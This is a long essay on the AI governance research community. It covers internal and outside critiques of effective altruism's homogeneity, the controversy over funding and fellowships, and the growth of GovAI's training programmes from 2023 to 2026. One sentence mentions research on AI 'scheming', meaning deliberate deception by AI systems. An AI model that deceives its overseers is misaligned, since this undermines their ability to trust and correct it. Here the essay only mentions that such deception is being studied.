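One outsider can reduce the variance more than those 75 recruits, but only if the others listen. Suppose the outsider's errors have the same variance as everyone else's but are uncorrelated with them. Counting the outsider equally among 26 people lowers the group's variance from 0.52s² to about 0.48s², while giving the outsider about a third of the total weight lowers it to 0.34s². Hiring someone different therefore achieves little in an institute where a few like-minded people make the decisions, so Cremer's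 concern about hierarchy matters as much as her concern about hiring.

Independence also matters for finding problems that nobody has thought of, where averages don't help. If each of 25 researchers has a 10 per cent chance of spotting a flaw in a proposal, the chance that at least one of them will spot it is 93 per cent if they think independently, but only 10 per cent if they all think exactly alike.

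All of this depends on r, which nobody seems to have measured for governance researchers. Two people who both want to prevent human extinction can still make unrelated factual mistakes about export controls, especially if one has read Chinese policy documents and the other has worked in Congress. Shared values raise r when the people who hold them also have the same teachers, reading and assumptions. Cremer assumed that shared values and these other similarities would go together, which the field's common reading lists make plausible but don't establish.

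Demographic variety need not lower r either. A man and a woman who took the same course and read the same blogs may make the same mistakes, and two men of the same age may make different ones if one is a trade lawyer and the other a nuclear inspector. Cremer treated demographic figures only as a rough sign of how differently people think. Replacing one discipline with another is not enough by itself, because the errors of 25 administrative lawyers from the same law school could be as highly correlated as those of 25 philosophers.

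### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, took the argument to research on existential risk. They were criticising their own field, since Cremer worked at FHI and Luke Kemp was the CSER researcher who had come from climate negotiations. They argued that its best-known work relied on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs:

- transhumanism: it would be valuable for humans to become, or give rise to, enhanced beings with longer and richer lives
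- total utilitarianism: the best outcome contains the most wellbeing in total, so adding happy people improves the world
- strong longtermism: in at least some situations, people ought to choose whatever they expect to be best for the distant future

Not every researcher Cremer and Kemp had in mind accepted all three. But Nick Bostrom's influential definition of existential risk included a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible control over nature. By that definition, a billion years of sustainable and equal living without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe, just like extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp thought most people would find this strange.

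Cremer and Kemp had limited direct evidence that the outlook is rare. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent were men. Cremer and Kemp admitted that nobody knew how many people in the general population would accept transhumanist ideas. Still, it is hard to believe that most people in the world hold all three beliefs.

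Cremer and Kemp argued that it is dangerous to let a small group with unusual values decide which risks everyone should take, because nobody knows which moral view is right. They did not argue that an unpopular belief must be false.

Cremer and Kemp's main example from AI policy was *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the FHI philosopher Toby Ord. Ord considered AI the largest existential risk of the coming century, but recommended research on making advanced AI safe rather than delaying it, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, repeated the recommendation in a report for policymakers. Cremer and Kemp noticed that researchers on existential risk were often more willing to stop dangerous work in biology than in AI. They suggested that this might be because advanced AI, unlike experiments that make viruses more dangerous,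 is central to the techno-utopian future.

This is a good example of how shared values could narrow the policies a field considers. But researchers may simply have thought a halt to AI was impossible, as many of them said. Their later views give that explanation some support, since by 2024 most of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI.

Cremer and Kemp also criticised Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", which GovAI had counted among its own research. Bostrom described a system in which everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones so that the authorities could stop anyone about to use a catastrophic technology. Cremer and Kemp feared that such ideas would help aspiring autocrats. One reader objected that Bostrom was describing what would be necessary if his hypothesis were true, and that he had discussed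 the dangers of surveillance at length. Cremer and Kemp replied that readers' impressions matter too, and that Bostrom had published the paper in a policy journal with a box of policy implications.

"Democratising Risk" recommended four reforms. Researchers should study the causes of extinction separately from the ethics of which futures are desirable, state their moral and factual assumptions openly, and learn from climate science and disaster research. The fourth and most important reform was to bring in people who think differently and let ordinary citizens judge policy recommendations, for instance in assemblies. The paper supported this with theoretical work on diverse groups of problem-solvers and evidence that democracies avoid famines.

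Cremer and Kemp wrote that analytic moral philosophers dominated the field "at the highest levels". This fits FHI and its director, but not the governance researchers, whose known degrees were mostly in other subjects. Cremer and Kemp's criticism of the field's outlook is more relevant to AI governance than their description of its disciplines.

### Does a small group's work have to represent everyone?

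Some readers thought Cremer and Kemp put too much faith in majorities. Most people once held abhorrent views about slavery and women, and reformers such as Jeremy Bentham were in a small minority. One reader pointed out that the scientists on the UN's climate panel are mostly highly educated Western men, yet few people would replace them with a citizens' assembly.

Cremer and Kemp answered that they did not want to replace experts. In existing climate assemblies, a representative sample of citizens hears from scientists before making recommendations. The same division of labour seems sensible for AI. Specialists can better estimate how likely an accident is, but they have no special authority over how much risk other people should accept in return for faster medical progress.

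One reader also complained that money for work on existential risk went mostly to wealthy Western organisations when it could have gone to the global poor. The reply was that an organisation's effect depends mainly on what it does, and that its staff's background is a poor guide to this. Open Philanthropy, for example, had funded pandemic preparation for years before Covid. The pandemic pushed millions of people in poorer countries into extreme poverty, and better preparation would have helped them regardless of who did the work.

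This answers the complaint about benefits well, but researchers who sincerely want to help people far away can still misjudge what those people need.

### What happened when the draft circulated

Cremer (2021) writes in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* that the published paper was version 28. She and Kemp had consulted about 20 reviewers, choosing around half of them because they were likely to disagree. Many reviewers gave helpful criticism, but others accused the two of bad intentions, and the dispute cost them friends, collaborators and mentors.

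Cremer wrote that some reviewers tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Senior scholars told her and Kemp privately that criticising the movement's central figures could cost them funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. By Cremer and Kemp's count, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million in grants related to potential risks from AI by December 2021, so a researcher who lost its support would have had few comparable funders to turn to.

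Funders quickly replied in public. William MacAskill apologised for what the authors had gone through and offered to fund or otherwise encourage thorough criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. An Open Philanthropy employee wrote that anyone who had predicted the organisation would be angry did not speak for it. The head of EA Funds, which makes smaller grants, also wanted to support critiques of popular ideas.

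The replies are evidence that leaders engaged with critics, but a promise in a comment does not show how anyone will judge the next grant application. Cremer did not report losing a grant, and she said that she and Kemp did not know whether the fears were justified, though even unjustified fear can keep people quiet.

The paper's quality may also explain some of the hostility. One commenter thought it covered too much and often asserted problems without arguing for them. The main example was "differential technological development", the idea of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp had called its advantages over outright bans unclear without arguing the point. According to Cremer and Kemp, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER called the paper polemical. They replied that they had meant to list open questions, as a research agenda does, and that nobody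 expects the field's orthodox papers to answer every objection.

A later commenter wrote that Émile Torres, by then a fierce public critic of longtermism, had been a co-author at first. Some reviewers may have been reacting to Torres as much as to the argument. Cremer's account is therefore good evidence that scholars feared the funders, but weaker evidence that the movement rejected criticism because its members were too alike.

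### "Sam" and the missing experts

In November 2022 the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX wiped out the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's largest donors. Two months later, about ten anonymous effective altruists published "Doing EA Better". Its section on the movement's makeup, *We are incredibly homogenous* (2023), describes a typical member, called "Sam", as a white man in his twenties or thirties who studied analytic philosophy, mathematics, computer science or economics at an elite university. He is also a utilitarian, an atheist and a political centrist.

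The movement's surveys support much of this portrait, but not its description of members' politics, since most respondents leaned left. One reader also found the portrait unwelcoming to the members it left out. The anonymous critics went too far when they called 80,000 Hours "noticeably uninterested" in people from the humanities and social sciences. The organization's 2017 guide to AI policy, for example, had recommended several social sciences.

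Their complaint about hiring deserves more attention. They claimed that institutions often preferred inexperienced people who shared the movement's outlook to experts who did not. The extract has no hiring figures to support this, but some of the proposed remedies were specific:

- choose experts for middle and senior research posts, even over prominent effective altruists
- stop requiring previous involvement in the movement, and stop assuming in job advertisements that every applicant identifies with it
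- recruit from a wider range of universities
- hire some people with unorthodox views, so that teams include someone who really disagrees
- survey the movement's intellectual diversity

"Doing EA Better" called for institutions to hire more outsiders, "providing that they care about doing the most good", and accepted that colleagues need some beliefs in common. This conceded part of the usual defence of homogeneity, that a new field needs a shared framework because researchers who mean different things by "existential risk" will struggle to build on one another's work. In the discussion of Cremer and Kemp's paper, one commenter warned that funders who disagreed too much could split the movement or leave it too vague to be useful. A reader of "Doing EA Better" thought that an organisation that hired many outsiders and let its staff run it would no longer belong to effective altruism.

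That would be a serious problem for an organisation that promotes effective altruism, but much less so for an institute that studies AI governance, which can do its job whether or not its staff belong to the movement. Researchers who share a framework can also agree on definitions and on what would count as evidence, yet reach different conclusions and make quite different mistakes about Congress or the Chinese state.

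The anonymous critics also claimed that the movement welcomed technical corrections but resisted "deep" criticism of its leaders or assumptions. Replying in *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, one writer offered a simpler explanation, that many deep critiques fail because their arguments are bad. The writer added that no movement would enthusiastically fund people who call it morally corrupt. Both explanations can be true of different critiques, so counting the rejected ones would not show whether the movement resists deep criticism.

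### The pluralism statement

FHI and CSER themselves held a workshop on the subject in May 2023. Researchers who attended then wrote the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman and colleagues, 2023), which 18 people signed. The signatories included Anders Sandberg of FHI, Matthijs Maas, who had worked with GovAI's network and was by then at the Legal Priorities Project, and Florian Jehn, who later led the review of research on global catastrophic risks. By this point, established researchers supported the criticism, as well as junior or anonymous ones.

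The signatories thought evidence about existential risk was too sparse to justify relying on one method. Trying several would hedge against error, and disagreement might produce ideas nobody would have had alone. They also argued that reducing these risks takes broad coalitions, which a more varied field would build more easily. Earlier critics had stressed this political reason less.

Their list of disciplines that the field often neglected included political science, peace and conflict studies, anthropology, sociology, archaeology and the social study of science and technology, but not law. They also wanted more people from outside the United States and northern Europe, and for the community as a whole, rather than a few funders, to decide which approaches to support. They admitted that this would take time and money, cause more conflict and make it harder to agree quickly on priorities.

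One commenter wanted the anonymous critics to say which perspectives deserved more attention and which did not. Another accused them of wanting only left-wing kinds of diversity and doubted that they would welcome Trump supporters. The second commenter was uncharitable but had identified a real gap, since conservatives were among the least represented groups in the movement and hiring more anthropologists and sociologists is unlikely to bring in many. The critics had at least included political beliefs among the differences they wanted employers to look for.

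A third commenter, who knew CSER well, said the centre had meant to make room for unorthodox approaches, but its more activist groups were so visible that outsiders took their views for those of the whole centre. Quieter dissenters, the commenter said, found it harder to be heard.

### What the movement changed

After the funders offered to support criticism, Cremer, the movement's best-known internal critic, sent them a draft list of proposals, *EA Structural Reforms*. She divided it into reforms she was fairly sure about and ideas that needed more research. The first group included protection for whistleblowers, fuller reporting of conflicts of interest and collective decisions about grants. She also wanted each institution to halve its reliance on the movement's funders within five years. The second group included proposals to hire more people from outside the movement, represent neglected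 academic fields and survey intellectual diversity. She was thus more confident about changing how the movement's institutions made decisions than about changing whom they employed.

The anonymous critics later complained that leaders had rejected even small experiments with collective decision-making and had given little explanation. They also pointed to the movement's 2022 contest for criticism, where a pseudonymous entrant had warned about conflicts of interest in taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. The entrant won nothing, though the warning soon looked well founded. One missed entry is weak evidence about the contest as a whole.

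The clearest organised response came in 2023, when Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism, Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute and Sam Donald of Open Philanthropy examined possible reforms. Wise interviewed about 20 people in six countries and read almost everything posted about reform on the EA Forum in the previous year. The three finished their materials in November 2023, according to *Update on project on reforms at EA organizations*.

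*2023 project on reforms in EA* (Wise, Gooen and Donald, 2023) collects their output, which included advice for boards, conflict-of-interest policies for grantmakers and a guide to whistleblowing. Two of these subjects were among the reforms Cremer had been surest about. None of the titles concerns hiring, academic disciplines or the movement's demographic makeup. The three also published a list, dating from around July 2023, of possible projects, most of which no one had yet taken on.

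Organisations could ignore this guidance, and it came after a financial scandal that probably did more than the earlier essays to create demand for it. There is no good evidence that the internal critics changed whom the AI governance institutes hired in these years. No one seems to have carried out the survey of intellectual diversity that both Cremer and the anonymous critics requested.

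## Criticism from outside the movement, 2022 to 2026

Effective altruism's internal critics wanted the movement to tolerate more disagreement, while outside critics more often objected to one movement having so much influence over AI. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, made this objection in a 2022 Wired essay, "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety.'" According to We Count's library entry on the essay, she examined how the movement had influenced the AI research agenda and created a race to develop harmful systems.

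This criticism concerns what the movement led people to build, so hiring more women or lawyers would not answer it. Gebru took the argument further in a 2024 paper with the philosopher Émile Torres, who had spent ten years among the people the paper criticises. They grouped effective altruism and longtermism with five related ideologies, including transhumanism and rationalism, under the acronym TESCREAL. In an interview about the paper (Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*), Torres said that the profit motive explains half or less of what the leading AI companies do. Torres said that DeepMind's founders, for instance, had believed superintelligence would bring either utopia or extinction, and thought that almost nobody would be discussing artificial general intelligence today without such ideas.

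Torres may be right about the founders' motives, but nobody can check what would have happened without these ideologies. Torres's argument concerns companies and technical AI safety, and it applies to governance mainly through the early institutes' hosts and funders, since GovAI belonged to Bostrom's institute and depended on Open Philanthropy. It is less convincing about researchers such as Dafoe, who studied the causes of war before AI.

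### How a community passes on its ideas

The same issue of the journal First Monday contained the fullest academic study of the community, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton. An epistemic culture is how a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. Ahmed and her colleagues argued that effective altruists, longtermists and people worried about existential risk had merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", whose recruitment and research reinforced each other.

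Ahmed described the work in episode 101 of the philosophy podcast *Overthink*. The team began in 2022 by examining grants from the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's charity, to see who did AI safety work. They then studied four places where the community develops its ideas and passes them on.

They looked first at online forums and career advice. Members of the movement post research on forums without peer review, and others quickly build on it because they think AI safety is urgent. 80,000 Hours told readers that many people worked on AI ethics but hardly anyone worked on existential safety, and it listed jobs where readers could help. Newcomers tended to read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice*.

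Forecasting was the second site. A prediction that human-level AI will arrive within a few years gives people a reason to change careers now and makes slow academic work seem hard to justify. Ahmed wondered what people who expected utopia or disaster within three to five years would say if neither came.

The third site was AI safety research, where she thought progress was hard to measure because the community defined its goals loosely. She saw value in limited technical fixes, such as marking a chatbot's output so readers can identify it, but doubted that such work needed a story about saving humanity. The fourth site was prize competitions, which are more open than personal referrals because they can reach people who know nobody in the field. But the sponsor sets the question and chooses the judges, so entrants have a reason to adopt the sponsor's assumptions.

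*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights two other findings from the study, that the community relied heavily on trust and reputation and that a fairly small group had a large influence on policy. As a remedy, it proposes a code of research practice that would require researchers to document their work and let others verify it. This would help outsiders challenge a claim without first joining the community. It would do less to widen the range of questions researchers ask, because a homogeneous group could document its work perfectly and still never study, for example, how a bill gets through Congress.

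### What the study can and cannot count

A study like this can show how someone becomes a member, what they learn on the way, and why membership is hard to count. Ahmed kept meeting people who wore effective altruism merchandise but said they didn't really identify with the movement and just liked the community. If a survey had asked them whether they were effective altruists, they might have answered no, although they had friends in the movement, went to its events and read the same material.

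The study can't show what proportion of AI safety researchers came in this way. A team that starts with one funder's grants will find people with connections to that funder, and will probably miss a civil servant who took up AI policy at work. Receiving a grant is also weak evidence that someone shares the funder's views. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors had used Future Fund money to get out of a semester's teaching, without asking what the fund was trying to promote.

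A survey is more useful for estimating proportions. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports the answers of 329 people who named their main influences in 2023 without a list to choose from. A quarter named a university group among their top four and 20 per cent named 80,000 Hours, which supports Ahmed's emphasis on community-building. Only 4 per cent named Bostrom's writing and 4 per cent Ord's, though many more may have read the books. These percentages apply only to the people the survey reached.

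Ahmed's team reported that people in AI safety came mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. That is a fair description of technical safety, but it does not match the known degrees of GovAI's early researchers.

She also said that the community borrowed selectively from philosophy and geopolitics and was less interdisciplinary than people claimed. She researched China, and thought AI safety advocates had accepted American fears about it. She had heard them say that if advanced AI turned out badly, it would at least be better coming from the United States. Some people in governance do talk this way, but the early governance researchers also produced some of the best evidence against such fears, including Jeffrey Ding's 2018 finding that China was well behind and far from united. Her criticism on this point fits the wider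 community better than it fits GovAI.

### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Bordelon reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains people for policy jobs and places them. Current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, which were both important in writing AI rules. Others worked at CSET and RAND, a large research organisation that advises the government.

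Horizon was well funded for a young organisation. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Good Ventures, the Moskovitz and Tuna foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, on top of seed money from Open Philanthropy. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the First Monday issue, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spent $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. He called this part of a "funnel" into one ideology and asked how many other views it crowded out.

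Horizon was also linked to the early community through its founder, whom Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* identifies as Remco Zwetsloot. He had worked at CSET while GovAI listed him as an affiliate.

The network's critics in Bordelon's reporting feared that the fellows would turn Congress's attention towards long-term risks and away from immediate rules that would restrict technology companies. They found this suspicious because Open Philanthropy had ties to some of those companies. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) named OpenAI and Anthropic and described the influence as covert.

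"Covert" seems too strong, since Horizon published many of the placements on its website, but a voter would still have had trouble learning who paid the adviser in a senator's office. The evidence for undue influence is also incomplete. The reports established who paid the fellows and where they worked, but not what they advised or whether a bill changed as a result. Finding that out would require comparing the offices that had fellows with similar offices that didn't, and nobody seems to have done so. Still, a dozen people could matter a great deal in 2023, because few congressional staff knew much about AI.

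Effective altruists were divided over how to respond. In the thread *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA*, the original poster objected to the implication that the movement was secretly extending its reach into government. One commenter accused Politico of a history of bad faith but conceded part of the criticism, citing a claim by Holly Elmore, a campaigner for a pause in AI development. Elmore had said that many of the movement's institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause because they could lose influence with AI companies. If she was right, funders avoiding the remedies that companies disliked most was a greater danger than fellows talking about extinction.

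Founders Pledge, which advises donors, presents Horizon as a success and notes that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. This record gives donors a reason to give more, but it would worry Metcalf, because a temporary fellowship that always leads to a government career has a lasting effect.

The concern extended to Britain, where Politico had also tracked the growing influence of groups linked to effective altruism on AI policy, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. One link to the early community was Jade Leung, formerly of GovAI, who became a senior official at the UK AI Security Institute. But she also had a doctorate in AI governance, so her appointment is as consistent with the government hiring for expertise as with a network placing its members.

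### Outsiders who claim expertise

Horizon's defenders could say that it gave lawmakers badly needed experts. Taillandier and colleagues directly studied whether effective altruists are experts on the subjects they take up. The AI part of their research draws on 46 interviews with effective altruists, transhumanists and researchers on existential risk in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London between 2016 and 2021, and on 15 later interviews about AI safety.

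They concluded that effective altruists not only fund a field but also dispute who its experts are and replace the experts' categories with their own. The clearest example comes from tropical medicine, where specialists had created the label "neglected tropical diseases" for illnesses that received less attention than malaria, tuberculosis and HIV. Max Dalton, who had studied philosophy, politics and economics and later ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, put all of these diseases in one group. He argued that even malaria, tuberculosis and HIV lacked funding compared with other illnesses.

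That was a reasonable way to compare donations, but outsiders can repeat mistakes they lack the expertise to notice. In 2012 the charity Giving What We Can revised its estimate of how much good deworming treatments do after medical reviewers found significant errors in the underlying figures. One effective altruist asked the interviewers how far a "smart but non-expert person" could get by reading.

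How much a field needs people with prior expertise probably depends on how quickly its errors come to light. In medicine, trials and reviewers can correct a newcomer's estimate within a few years. Someone who misjudges how states would respond to an AI treaty may not find out until the treaty fails, so AI governance has a greater need for people who already know how treaties work.

Taillandier and colleagues also found that effective altruists disagreed about their own methods, contrary to accounts that treat them as all thinking alike. Some wanted philanthropists to bet on radical technological breakthroughs, while others preferred steady progress under expert management. Several doubted the movement's calculations, and one compared the expected values in longtermist arguments to "magic numbers".

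### Insularity, and readers who thought the charge out of date

By late 2025, similar complaints were appearing in Transformer, a publication much closer to the field. Celia Ford's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, dealt mostly with technical research. Ford thought safety researchers had left universities for good reasons, including slow peer review and a lack of computing power, but had also lost the outside scrutiny that universities provide.

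Several of her examples concern recruitment. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen people for a new team, told her that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. Writers must earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours, and its founder and several of its researchers came from the companies whose models it tests.

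Ford also described a paper that compared research on "scheming", or deliberate deception by AI systems, with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. The paper raised the concern that a small, tight-knit group who already expected AI to be dangerous might read too much into ambiguous behaviour, as the ape researchers had.

One Transformer reader thought most of the essay was a few years out of date, because training programmes no longer recruited mainly among effective altruists and rationalists, and BlueDot Impact was paying for advertisements on LinkedIn. Another pointed out that most MATS scholars publish at a main conference, and that the UK AI Security Institute had offered £15 million in grants as part of an effort to involve traditional academics. A third argued that fast-moving fields are always insular and that outside review would only slow them down. The first two objections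 describe real changes, though the advertisements are not evidence of who was selected.

One reader doubted that the criticism applied to governance research, or thought it applied only "to a much lesser degree". That seems right about publication, since by 2020 GovAI's researchers were writing for established political science journals, whose reviewers had no reason to share their views on AI. But funding seems to have been at least as concentrated in governance as in technical research. Ford reports that Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, and the early governance institutes depended on the same donor at least as heavily as technical ones did.

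### Does the field need ordinary people?

Ford returned to the subject in April 2026 with a Transformer article, *The AI safety movement needs normies* (slang for ordinary people). She had watched a San Francisco protest against the AI race that drew a couple of hundred people at most, nearly all white and most of them men. She argued that the field had worked through private meetings with policymakers, partly from a reasonable fear that publicity would start a race, and had left public anger about AI to populists and industry lobbyists.

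Ford's evidence about who is missing is mixed. A 2025 poll by Seismic found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet few women work in AI safety, especially in technical roles. Ford also named content moderators in Nairobi and women humiliated by fake sexual images among the people AI already harms but the field rarely includes. But she conceded that no effort to diversify the field had yet succeeded, so no figures showed that diversifying it would make AI laws easier to pass. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, told her that people in the field rarely act without firm proof that something will work.

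Some insiders agreed with part of this. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about the field's mistakes, and too much theoretical argument was one of the most common answers. Ford adds that some of them also complained of insularity. However, the interviewees differed widely in what they blamed.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, rejected Ford's remedy. He thought the field's main assets were its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy popular movement could waste both. He also thought a campaign that takes up data centres, children's safety and jobs might drop extinction risk when bargaining over a bill. Alex McCoy of Humans First replied that Congress will write AI laws anyway and will listen to whichever groups turn up.

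They disagree partly because they have different kinds of organisation in mind. A campaign needs many supporters, so it fails if it attracts only a narrow group. A research institute can give good advice about export controls without resembling the electorate, provided some of its staff understand the politics. Ford's essay is therefore a stronger criticism of AI safety as a political movement than of an institute like GovAI.

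A Transformer reader similarly complained that Ford had confused AI safety with the much broader subject of AI governance, since unemployment is a problem for governments but has little to do with whether a system obeys its operators. The same reader thought it made no sense to put the worst affected first when extinction would affect everybody equally, and noted that experiments had since demonstrated some of the dangers that early researchers had only theorised about. The first objection supports Ford's case on governance, because if governance includes unemployment, the field has more reason to hire people who understand labour markets and welfare.

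Other readers described how outsiders were treated once they got in. One wrote that newcomers who didn't accept the prevailing pessimism were "made to feel crazy or ostracized". Another said that people took the courses, volunteered and finally got hired, only to find that colleagues regarded them as intellectually inferior. Both comments are anonymous and neither writer named the organisations involved, but they fit Cremer's fear that dissenters would leave or keep quiet, which more open recruitment would not prevent.

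### Shared problems, separate communities

Gebru and other researchers who study present harms often described AI ethics and AI safety as rivals. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, tried to measure how much the two camps' research differs. They collected 1,770 papers from the two largest AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, then used software to group the titles and abstracts by topic and classified the risks and remedies by hand.

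The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that had already happened, and the safety papers more with dangers that future capabilities might bring. Researchers in both groups worried about opaque systems, irreproducible results, and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to start from these shared problems. They contrast this approach with attacking the other side, avoiding the disagreement, and sharing a conference while working separately, which can lead each camp to reinvent the other's ideas.

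Unlike most of the outside criticism, this comparison included governance researchers, since some of the safety papers came from GovAI, FHI, CSER and RAND. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose the ethics papers by conference and many of the safety papers by their authors' employers, which may explain part of the difference between the two sets. They also left out blog posts, where safety researchers do much of their arguing, and legal and governance work on AI ethics published outside the two conferences.

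They warned against assuming that everyone in AI safety is a committed longtermist, and against reducing AI ethics to fairness in algorithms. They chose not to study how to bring the two communities themselves together, which they thought would take anthropological or sociological research. A governance institute could therefore follow their advice, work on transparency with ethics researchers, and still hire the same kind of people as before.

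## New employers and training programmes, 2022 to 2026

In 2021, only a handful of institutes offered full-time work on governing advanced AI, and the same few donors funded most of them. By 2026, governments, AI companies and dozens of non-profits were hiring, and newcomers could choose between several large training programmes. The main causes were probably OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and the collapse of FTX in November 2022, the AI safety bodies that several governments set up from 2023, and FHI's closure in 2024.

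### What changed the job market

ChatGPT gave millions of people their first direct experience of a capable AI system. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), Ben Garfinkel wrote that policymakers had "quite abruptly" woken up to the possibility that AI could transform the world. GovAI's fellowship had 670 applicants in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and 9,700 in 2024, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Public attention doesn't fully explain this increase, as there were also far more jobs in the field by then.

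Governments created many of those jobs. In 2023 Britain launched its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), the US president ordered federal agencies to study and manage a wide range of AI risks, and the EU prepared to pass its AI Act. GovAI reported that governments and companies were struggling to hire or train the experts they needed, and that it was seeing more openings than ever. Taxpayers fund government posts, so the field could grow without a philanthropist approving each new team.

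The collapse of FTX affected the field's funding and reputation more than its jobs. It ended the FTX Future Fund, a large new source of grants for AI safety, and left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It also made visible ties to effective altruism more awkward for anyone advising governments. GovAI left Effective Ventures in 2024, having said beforehand that independence would help it build a global presence and closer relationships with partners. It did not give FTX as a reason, though the scandal probably played some part.

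The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) probably eliminated few governance jobs, because GovAI had left three years earlier and FHI had been under a hiring freeze since 2020. The freeze may have mattered more. FHI had selected many of the field's first researchers, and the freeze stopped it from selecting more just before demand for them grew rapidly.

### GovAI becomes a training organisation

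After GovAI left Oxford, Garfinkel wrote that the move had given it more flexibility in hiring, fundraising and starting new programmes. GovAI raised $3.8 million that year. The Centre for Effective Altruism replaced Oxford's philosophy faculty as its host, which tied GovAI more closely to the effective altruism movement for the next three years. As fiscal sponsor, the Centre provided the legal and administrative structure that a small non-profit would otherwise have to build for itself.

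GovAI used its new freedom mainly to train people. In its reports for 2023 and 2024, it describes research and developing talent as the two ways it pursues its mission. Its fellowship took five people in 2019 and 12 in 2022, then grew much faster.

| Year | Applications | Fellows | GovAI's total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 670 | 24 | $3.9 million |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | $6.1 million |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | $11.9 million |

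The 2025 figures come from GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), although Garfinkel's introduction to the report gives 74 fellows instead of 81. The larger number fits GovAI's reported increase of 125 per cent. On these figures, GovAI accepted about one in 28 applicants in 2023 and one in 222 in 2025. Some of the extra applications may not reflect serious interest, since AI has made them much quicker to write. Still, GovAI noticed more mid- and late-career applicants from neighbouring fields.

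GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to London in April 2025 and held its first Washington fellowship that October. It expected to host about 100 fellows in 2026. GovAI first advertised the Washington fellowship with a stipend of $18,000 for three months (Ogar, 2025, *Centre for the Governance of AI DC Fellowship 2025/2026*). By summer 2026 it was offering $21,000 (GovAI, *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*). London fellows receive £12,000 and help with travel.

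Since summer 2026 the London fellowship has had two tracks. Fellows on the research track choose their own topic and work with a supervisor, much as earlier fellows did. Those on the applied track do a practical project proposed by GovAI or a partner organisation, such as running an event series or designing a course for policymakers. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists the UK AI Security Institute among the partners. GovAI created the applied track because employers were short of managers, communications staff and people who could deal with policymakers. FHI had also been short of managers in 2017.

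People who can't leave a job for three months can instead take a short policy course from GovAI, which piloted it in 2023. Sixteen people completed a 12-week version in 2025. The 2026 edition was for people already working in the US government and at think tanks. According to GovAI, it was free, took five hours a week and met after normal working hours. This avoids several of the obstacles that kept participants in earlier programmes young, though it mainly helps people who already have a policy job.

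GovAI also offers one-year visiting posts, which 15 people held in 2025. Some of them spent part of the year on secondment to Britain's technology department or the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In 2026 GovAI added a salaried year for people who want to start an organisation, with $150,000 in seed money from partner funders.

The people running GovAI's programmes have changed too. Valerie Belu, who became director of talent in June 2025, has a doctorate in politics and a master's degree in comparative government, a field close to the domestic politics that GovAI's early researchers rarely studied. In 2023, GovAI partly filled its gap in economics by hiring Sam Manning, its first staff researcher on automation and jobs.

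### Where the fellows went

GovAI's fellows from 2023 to 2025 went on to work for the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office, the US Department of Commerce, RAND, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others. A few joined organisations with quite different outlooks. One or more went to the AI Now Institute, which is known for criticising the technology industry, and others to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the American right. In the early years, the community had few such ties to industry critics or the American right.

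According to GovAI, about 60 per cent of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the rest are in graduate education, temporary posts or other fields. In an earlier survey, the average respondent thought the fellowship had advanced their career by a year and increased their future impact by half. Neither result shows how much difference the fellowship made. A programme that picks one applicant in several hundred will choose people who were likely to do well anyway, and grateful alumni may be more willing to answer a survey.

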